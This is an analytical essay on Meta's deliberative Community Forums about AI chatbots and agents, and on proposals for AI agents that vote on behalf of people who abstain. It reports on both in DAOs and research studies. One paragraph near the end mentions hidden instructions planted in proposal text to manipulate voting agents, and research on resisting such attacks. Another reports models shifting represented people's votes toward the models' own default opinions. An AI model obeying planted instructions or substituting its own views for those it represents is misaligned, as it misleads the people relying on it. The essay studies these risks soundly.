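A deliberative poll ends with a survey instead of the voted recommendations of a citizens' assembly. A recruited sample of people fills in a questionnaire, reads briefings, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. Meta has used this method since 2022 to ask people about its products, including AI chatbots. Asking the same questions before and after makes these polls a good test of whether ordinary people will learn about a company's rules once they have a reason to.

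### Virtual reality in 2022, chatbots in 2023

Meta calls these events Community Forums. After a pilot on climate misinformation, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, part of the university's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL).

Participants in the December 2022 forum discussed how platforms should deal with bullying in virtual reality, mainly in members-only spaces. Fourteen polling organizations recruited social media users in 32 countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 people deliberated in 23 languages, while a control group of similar size only answered the questionnaires. It doesn't say how many people the pollsters invited or what they paid.

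Participants rated 56 proposals. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, and support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a course rose from 67% to 78%. Participants were less supportive of harsh penalties, and only 43% wanted platforms to remove spaces with repeated bullying, up from 39%.

In October 2023, Meta held a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. YouGov recruited people from its opt-in panels in four countries that Meta had chosen. It asked everyone in a first survey whether they would like to join online discussions, then assigned those who were interested either to the forum or to a control group. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give the numbers at each step:

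| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Control group, both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 |

The 1,545 people who took part were 39% of those invited. They were 9.4% of everyone who answered the first survey, but this understates people's willingness because the control group could not attend. If 39% of everyone who was interested had attended, the share would have been 13%. That is well above the 2% to 5% who typically accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, but YouGov's panel members had already agreed to answer surveys, and attending online for a weekend takes less effort than spending several weekends in a meeting hall.

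### What deliberation does about rational ignorance

A deliberative poll changes several terms in the calculus of voting. As in ordinary surveys, a payment can compensate participants for their time. Meta also helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare, though neither its description of the forums nor Stanford's 2023 report specifies a payment.

Briefings make it easier for participants to learn about the issues. In 2023, participants received a written explanation of each issue with arguments for and against the proposals, and could watch a video version during the event. They did not have to find a company's rules, work out what was in dispute or look for critics.

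Discussion in groups of eight to ten gives people a reason to pay attention, which a fee alone does not. Someone who has to speak in front of the group will want to have something to say, and may persuade some of the others. Stanford's software manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have stayed silent. In 2022, 78% of participants said the members of their group had taken part about equally. But the small group does little to increase a person's influence on the result. In 2023, each American participant's answers were one set among 393, and Meta was free to ignore them all.

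The evidence on learning is positive but modest. In 2022, participants' scores on nine knowledge questions rose by about ten percentage points. In 2023, Chang and colleagues asked five questions, all of which the briefings answered. The average share of correct answers rose from 36% to 48% in Germany, from 35% to 45% in Spain and from 41% to 50% in the United States, but only from 30% to 34% in Brazil. Participants improved most on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. Even after the event, only 24% of American participants knew what kind of data large language models are trained on.

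Many participants therefore rated proposals about chatbots without understanding some of the basics. The report also omits the control group's knowledge scores, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

Some participants also learned about AI without being required to. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% before the forum to 71.3% after it, so nearly three in ten of those who had never used one tried one. This is evidence against the idea that people avoid learning simply because they find the subject dull.

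### How opinions changed

People can change their answers without deliberating, so Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. They did this for 36 proposals, which people had rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows the largest difference in each country.

| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
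|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's own country | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In the United States, more than a third of the change also appeared among people who had only filled in two surveys. In Germany, about half of the difference comes from a fall in the control group, which had received no new information. That fall may have been due to chance, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of deliberation.

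Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, especially on privacy and consent. For the other 114, an ordinary survey of the same people would probably have given Meta about the same averages. Stanford's researchers reply that an opinion is worth more if it has survived counterarguments. This is reasonable, but it matters little to a company that only wants the average rating.

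Some apparent changes of mind came from people who had no opinion at first. Support among Americans for limiting an entertainment chatbot to its role rose by 15.6 points, from 42.7% to 58.3%, while the share answering "do not know" fell by 10.6 points. The control group's average rating rose too, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

Participants in all four countries also became more positive about AI in general, by four to nine points. An outside advisory committee had checked the briefing materials, but critics might still suspect that they favored AI, since Meta sponsored the event. Trying a chatbot for the first time could also have made participants more positive. A control-group figure for this question would help show how much of the change came from the forum.

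### Who stayed away

Most of the losses came before the forum began. Two-thirds of the people YouGov surveyed were not interested, and 61% of those invited did not take part. The number of participants is almost the same as the number who completed the final survey, so the figures don't show how many people left partway through.

The control group offers an indirect test of whether people who attended differed from those who didn't. Its members had expressed the same interest but only had to answer another survey, and 74% did so. If attendance were unrelated to opinions, attendees and the control group should have given similar ratings beforehand, with significant differences on about two of the 36 proposals by chance. They differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but on 13 in Germany.

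Chang and colleagues consider the German differences small. The largest was on whether informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Participants rated this 3.77 on average, and the control group rated it 4.83. The control group probably includes many people who would have come if invited, so the gap between participants and those who stayed away is probably wider. If everyone invited had averaged 4.83, the 60% who stayed away would have averaged about 5.5, slightly in favor of the proposal, which participants opposed.

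A weekend of deliberation raised the German participants' rating to 4.31, still below the control group's. On this question, who attended affected the result more than the deliberation did.

The comparison can't detect differences between interested people and everyone else, because the control group also consisted of interested people. The participants' experience with chatbots strongly suggests that such differences existed. About 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot like ChatGPT, while seven months earlier, according to a figure cited by Huang and colleagues, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. YouGov weighted the sample by age, gender, education and race, which does not correct for such differences.

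American chatbot users were also 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to favor letting people use chatbots however they liked. If users made up 60% of participants but 30% of the population, a gap of 25 points would make the sample overstate public support by 7.5 points. Stanford's description of the participants as "highly representative" is therefore fair for age and gender but doubtful for experience with AI.

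### Forums on AI agents

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of just answering questions. It took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 887 participants. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. According to Meta, participants wanted agents to remember earlier conversations, provided users could see and control this. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardized ones.

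In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in an industry-wide forum, again organized by Stanford, with 503 participants from the United States and India. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest publicly available models, were not among the partners. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that universities and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefings and supplied some of the experts.

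Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They became more open to such uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and wanted it to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their location or language.

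Neither announcement gives percentages or the number of people invited, and neither mentions payment or a control group. If about half of the participants came from each country, even a random sample would have a margin of error of around six percentage points per country. The results can therefore support broad conclusions, such as that people want to approve risky actions, but not fine distinctions between similar rules. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

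### Who writes the proposals

Participants in these forums answer questions that others have chosen. Meta selects the topic, and in 2023 it also picked the countries. Small groups could write questions for the experts, but the final survey covered a list of proposals drawn up beforehand.

The wording of some proposals may have affected the results. All three proposals about chatbots using past conversations gave the purpose as offering "the best user experience", and none mentioned advertising or the risk of a data leak. The briefings may have covered these risks, but people rate a proposal partly on its stated purpose.

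Participants also rated each proposal separately, so they did not have to choose between conflicting aims. After deliberation, 83% of Brazilians favored using people's online activity to personalize chatbots if users gave permission, and 61% wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized responses that do not rely on such data. At least 44% must have supported both. A company could cite either majority to defend its design. Asking participants to rank the two would have shown which mattered more to them.

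### Whether Meta acted on the results

Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) called the recommendations non-binding but promised a public response and an explanation of any action. In the 2022 forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, though the people with the least confidence in Meta had probably declined to join.

Meta says the 2022 forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically, to creators of public worlds on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. But the forum focused on members-only spaces, and the proposals whose support grew most were about video access and training for creators.

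Meta says the 2023 forum influenced its chatbots' memory, their notifications to users and its choice of a more neutral default style. These changes broadly fit what participants said. But Meta might have made them anyway, and it describes the forum's influence too vaguely to check. OpenAI's account of its 2025 survey was more useful because it separated the changes the company adopted from those it postponed or rejected. Meta could do the same for each proposal that won a majority. Its page on the industry-wide forum lists no resulting actions.

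### Cost and publicity

Stanford's 2023 report gives no cost per participant, but the recruitment figures show why deliberation is expensive. YouGov interviewed more than ten people for each one who took part. If an interview cost $5 and each participant received $150 for the weekend, the total would be about $313,000, or $200 per participant, excluding experts, briefings and staff. The same money would buy nearly 63,000 ordinary survey responses at $5 each. Automated moderation keeps the cost down, since groups of eight to ten would otherwise have needed 150 to 200 human moderators.

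Broxmeyer writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that Meta publishes the results of its forums so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. This spreads the cost, though a forum's answers go out of date quickly when the technology changes. In October 2023, for example, few people had used an AI agent.

Few outsiders hear about these events. Meta's six forums since 2022, including the industry-wide one and one on wearable devices, had about 10,200 participants in total, 1.5% of the number who voted in Facebook's last ballot, in 2012. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* lists press coverage that includes specialist websites such as Social Media Today.

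## AI agents that vote or speak for people who stay away

A deliberative poll pays a few hundred people to learn about an issue and leaves everyone else as uninformed as before. Some researchers would rather have an AI model do the learning for everybody. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen's software agent learns their views and votes for them, perhaps on hundreds of separate policies. Current models predict many people's answers fairly well, but the main tests have covered people who did take part.

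### Briefing, approval and filling in

The most modest design is an assistant that explains the options to a person, who then votes. In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) propose that DAOs start this way and hand decisions over to AI agents step by step. They cite a study in which a model's recommendations matched about 97% of past human decisions, and simulations suggested such help could raise turnout by about 40%. If that is a relative increase, a similar gain would have raised turnout in Facebook's last vote from 0.067% to 0.094%.

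An agent can also prepare a vote for the person to approve. How much this raises turnout depends on what happens when the person doesn't reply. If they have to confirm each vote, many will ignore the request, as they ignored Facebook's emails. If silence counts as approval, agents will vote every time on behalf of everyone who has ever set one up.

A model can estimate the views of people who never took part from their age, education and similar details. These people have neither stated their views nor agreed to let the model represent them.

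### Accuracy for one person and for a total

A model can mispredict many people's votes and still get the total right if its errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people don't vote on a rule that 600 of them would have supported. A model that predicts 85% of their votes correctly makes 150 errors, and its predicted total depends on how many of those errors go each way.

| Supporters counted as opponents | Opponents counted as supporters | Correct for individuals | Predicted support (true figure 60%) |
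|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 85% | 60% |
| 90 | 60 | 85% | 57% |
| 150 | 0 | 85% | 45% |

The rule fails in the last row, although the model is as accurate for individuals there as in the first row. A model can also get the total right while being wrong about many individuals. If a model were given only the fact that 60% were in favor and assigned votes at random in that proportion, it would get the total right but match only 52% of individuals, so nobody could reasonably call it their representative.

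### Tests on Brazilian policies and a Swiss budget

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on 267 volunteers who had used a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programs. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on personal details such as their age, education and political leaning. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices from their personal details alone.

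The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's policies. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where that rule can't make a prediction.

Gudiño and colleagues then tested whether predictions could improve a small sample. The choices of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 67 people, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. An AI company that can pay for a sample of 1,000 people therefore has little need to add predicted participants. Predictions worked even better when they filled in the remaining answers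 of people who had already answered some questions. This could help a company that has hundreds of rules to ask about but can put only 20 or 30 questions to each person.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) studied abstention in *Generative AI voting*. Their models matched 84.5% of individual choices in three US presidential elections. In a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, the match fell to 28% for a trial ballot in a survey and under 6% for the real vote. The collective results matched better, at about 70% under counting methods that give each group of voters a proportional share of the winning projects. The researchers attribute this partly to the counting methods, because cheap projects need so little support that they tend to win regardless of who votes.

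To study abstention, Majumdar and colleagues used surveys to identify Aarau voters with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's votes and had a model vote in their place. This restored more of the original result than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. But all of these people had voted and answered surveys, including questions about the kinds of projects they preferred, and accuracy fell most when the model didn't get those project preferences. Real non-voters usually leave no such record. The researchers also exclude people who abstain on purpose, whom they don't think a model should represent.

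### What newer models can do

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1, short profiles of Americans who had voted in the same three presidential elections. The profiles included ideology, race, gender, age, education and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of 5,141 votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was only three points off overall, but much further off for some groups:

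| Voters in 2020 | Error in Claude's estimate of the Democratic share |
|---|---|
| All | 3.1 points too low |
| Men | 10.6 points too low |
| Women | 3.5 points too high |
| High school education or less | 10.8 points too low |
| Native Americans (89 people) | 13.5 points too high |
| Black voters | within 1 point |

Claude exaggerated real differences, making the gap between men and women about three times its true size. Asking it again didn't help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. The task was also fairly easy, since a person's ideology is a good predictor of which party they vote for, whereas no such label predicts how someone wants a chatbot to handle conflicting instructions.

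A model can learn more from a long interview or survey. Researchers call a model that answers as a particular person a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in an earlier project, twins built from interviews reached 83% of the highest accuracy one could expect on a general social survey, given that people don't always repeat their own answers. A model given only demographics reached 74%. In another project, twins built from surveys of 2,058 Americans predicted about 72% of answers correctly, which is 88% of the rate at which those people repeated their own answers.

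These figures can make twins look more personal than they are. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone is right 80% of the time without using any information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested for this and found that twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model without personal information. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.20, so the twins explained about 4% of the differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that many models' answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to the average person's. Collecting more data may not solve this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that the harder problem is working out which of a person's earlier answers matter for a new question.

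### Agents that already vote in DAOs

The largest documented trial took place at Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. In September 2024, its DAO lent the voting power of 7 million ARB tokens to a pool run by Event Horizon, to give people with few tokens more influence. Event Horizon's *The mission* reports that only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months, although the project had expected a few thousand. Each voter had far more voting power than their own tokens gave them, but this was not enough to bring people in.

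Event Horizon then offered AI agents that users could set up by answering questions for two minutes, and within two weeks it had about 150 voters. By default, the agents vote without any action from the user, according to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*. When a proposal appears, each agent receives it along with the user's stored preferences and the forum discussion. The agent votes for or against the proposal, or abstains, and records its reasons. Users can preview the vote and change it.

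The pool then casts all its tokens for whichever option wins among the agents. With 150 agents, 76 could therefore direct 7 million tokens. This made fake accounts a serious risk, and the project admitted to a recent incident with them. The project offered to have the pool abstain whenever its votes might decide a disputed proposal, which would have made the pool safer but left it with little power.

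In May 2025 L2BEAT, another delegate in the DAO, objected that members had never approved the change to AI voting. Members voted, with Event Horizon's support, to cut the pool to 100,000 ARB, and the other 6.9 million went back to the treasury. A Goverland record shows 384 votes within the pool on a single proposal that autumn. The number of votes had more than doubled, even though voting power per voter had fallen from about 43,000 ARB to about 260. New users may have joined, but an agent also keeps voting after its owner has lost interest. In its post, Event Horizon imagines agents that match their users' preferences 90% of the time, but it doesn't report how often they actually do.

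Polkadot, another blockchain network, has an AI delegate that doesn't try to represent individuals. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim proposed having three language models judge each spending proposal, one told to favor growth, one financial health and one security. The system votes yes or no only if at least two agree. The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, delegated votes to it. Karim argues in *Cybergov V0* that three judgments are better than one, but this holds only if the models don't all make the same mistakes.

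In a simulation reported in *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its votes agreed closely with the outcomes, but the agent had received data on how the voting had developed, the mood on the forum, and token prices up to three days after the vote. Agreement with outcomes is also a weak test, because if 95% of proposals pass, an agent that always votes yes agrees with 95% of outcomes.

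### Errors that fall on some groups

Agents may be least accurate for the people they are meant to help. Gudiño and colleagues found that all six models predicted the choices of liberals and college graduates better than those of other volunteers. If non-voters have less education than voters, using agents could add votes on their behalf but get their preferences wrong.

Changing the information a model gets about a voter can reduce these errors or increase them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes agents for small investors, cites evidence that models with more personal context show less bias. But Qi and colleagues found that leaving out gender cut Claude's largest error for men and women by 42%, and leaving out education cut the largest education error by 64%. Leaving out race made the errors for racial groups larger, and telling Claude not to underrepresent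 a voter's racial community doubled its worst racial error in 2020. Organizers can't know which effect to expect without real answers to compare, and people who never took part have also supplied the least personal context.

### Opinions that nobody formed

Many people have no opinion on a rule they have never heard of, so an agent that votes for them has to invent their opinion. Event Horizon replies that it doesn't matter who casts the vote, as long as it expresses what the user wants. This is reasonable if the user has clear values that clearly apply to the proposal. A person who always wants lower spending loses little by letting an agent reject expensive projects. The reply is less convincing when people change their minds after hearing the arguments, as some participants in Meta's forums did.

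Predicted votes can also outnumber real ones. Suppose a service has 20 million users, 100,000 of them vote on a proposal, and a model fills in the other 19.9 million votes. If the model overstates non-voters' support by three percentage points, the proposal gets 597,000 extra votes, about six times the number of people who voted. Organizers could avoid this by publishing the predicted votes separately and counting only the real ones, but the predictions would then serve only as an opinion poll.

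BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects more broadly to AI voting. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested in February 2026 that personal agents trained on people's past actions could vote for them in DAOs. BeTrueCore agrees that turnout is too low but would rather protect people's own votes with secret ballots. Secrecy may help people who fear pressure from others, but not those who lack time to study a proposal.

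### Who controls the agents

A company that supplies millions of agents could change an election with one software update. In the example above, moving 2% of the predicted votes from one side to the other would change the margin by 796,000 votes. The company might do this unintentionally, since any new version of a model may judge some proposals differently. If the vote concerns an AI company's own rules and the agents run on its model, that company also has a conflict of interest.

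Gudiño and colleagues see competition as a partial safeguard, because users can switch to another supplier, but they conclude that the models are not ready for real use. Cybergov publishes its code, inputs and outputs so that anyone can detect tampering, though this doesn't reveal bias within the models. A DAO could also limit the share of votes that AI agents may cast, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that none currently does. Polkadot's voters rejected a proposal for mandatory conflict-of-interest checks on AI delegates, according to Polkassembly.

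People who write proposals can also manipulate agents by hiding instructions to the model in the text. Karim had not decided how to handle such attempts when applying for the delegation. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied such attacks on models that summarize a group's views and tested training methods that make models more resistant. A misleading proposal can also fool a person, but the same hidden sentence could affect every agent that uses the same model.

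### Models that help to write their own rules

Using AI agents to set AI behavior norms is circular. A company trains a model to follow its rules, asks the model what absent users would want, and then revises the rules to match. If the training has affected the model's predictions, those predictions partly reflect the company's own opinions.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models vote for 100 fictional Americans, either by predicting each person's vote or by judging what would serve their interests. On disputed policies, Claude Sonnet's predictions matched its own default opinion for 57% of the people. When it gave most weight to their long-term interests, the figure rose to 72%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 63% to 83%. Across the models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

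When agents judged people's interests, their votes also moved toward expert opinion on subjects such as climate change. Supporters of such agents could count this as a benefit, but the models' own defaults agreed with the experts on all of these subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the change came from better judgment or a stronger shift toward the default. An agent that only predicts what the person would say is less prone to this shift, but not free of it. Using another company's model removes the direct conflict of interest, but the shift appeared in models from both companies tested.

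### Do agents cure rational ignorance?

A briefing reduces the time it takes to learn about an issue, but usually not by enough to make learning worthwhile for a voter. At $15 an hour, even a five-minute summary takes $1.25 of a person's time, about 3,000 times the $0.0004 that an informed vote was worth in the earlier example of a million voters. A briefing would be more useful to someone who already has a reason to learn, such as a member of a citizens' assembly.

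An automatic agent changes the calculation much more. Two minutes of setup costs 50 cents, or $0.0005 per vote if the agent votes 1,000 times. That is close to what an informed vote is worth, provided the agent's choices are as good as an informed user's. But even ten seconds spent checking each vote costs about four cents, or 100 times the vote's value, so a rational user would set up an agent and never check it. The agent's votes may be well informed, but high turnout would hide the fact that users know no more about the proposals than before and now also don't know which way their own votes went.

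Organizers could check the agents by paying a random sample of users to study a few rules and vote on them, then comparing each person's votes with their agent's. The sample's votes would make the agents unnecessary for those rules, so the comparison would be worth paying for only if it showed that the agents could be trusted on the many rules nobody had time to study.
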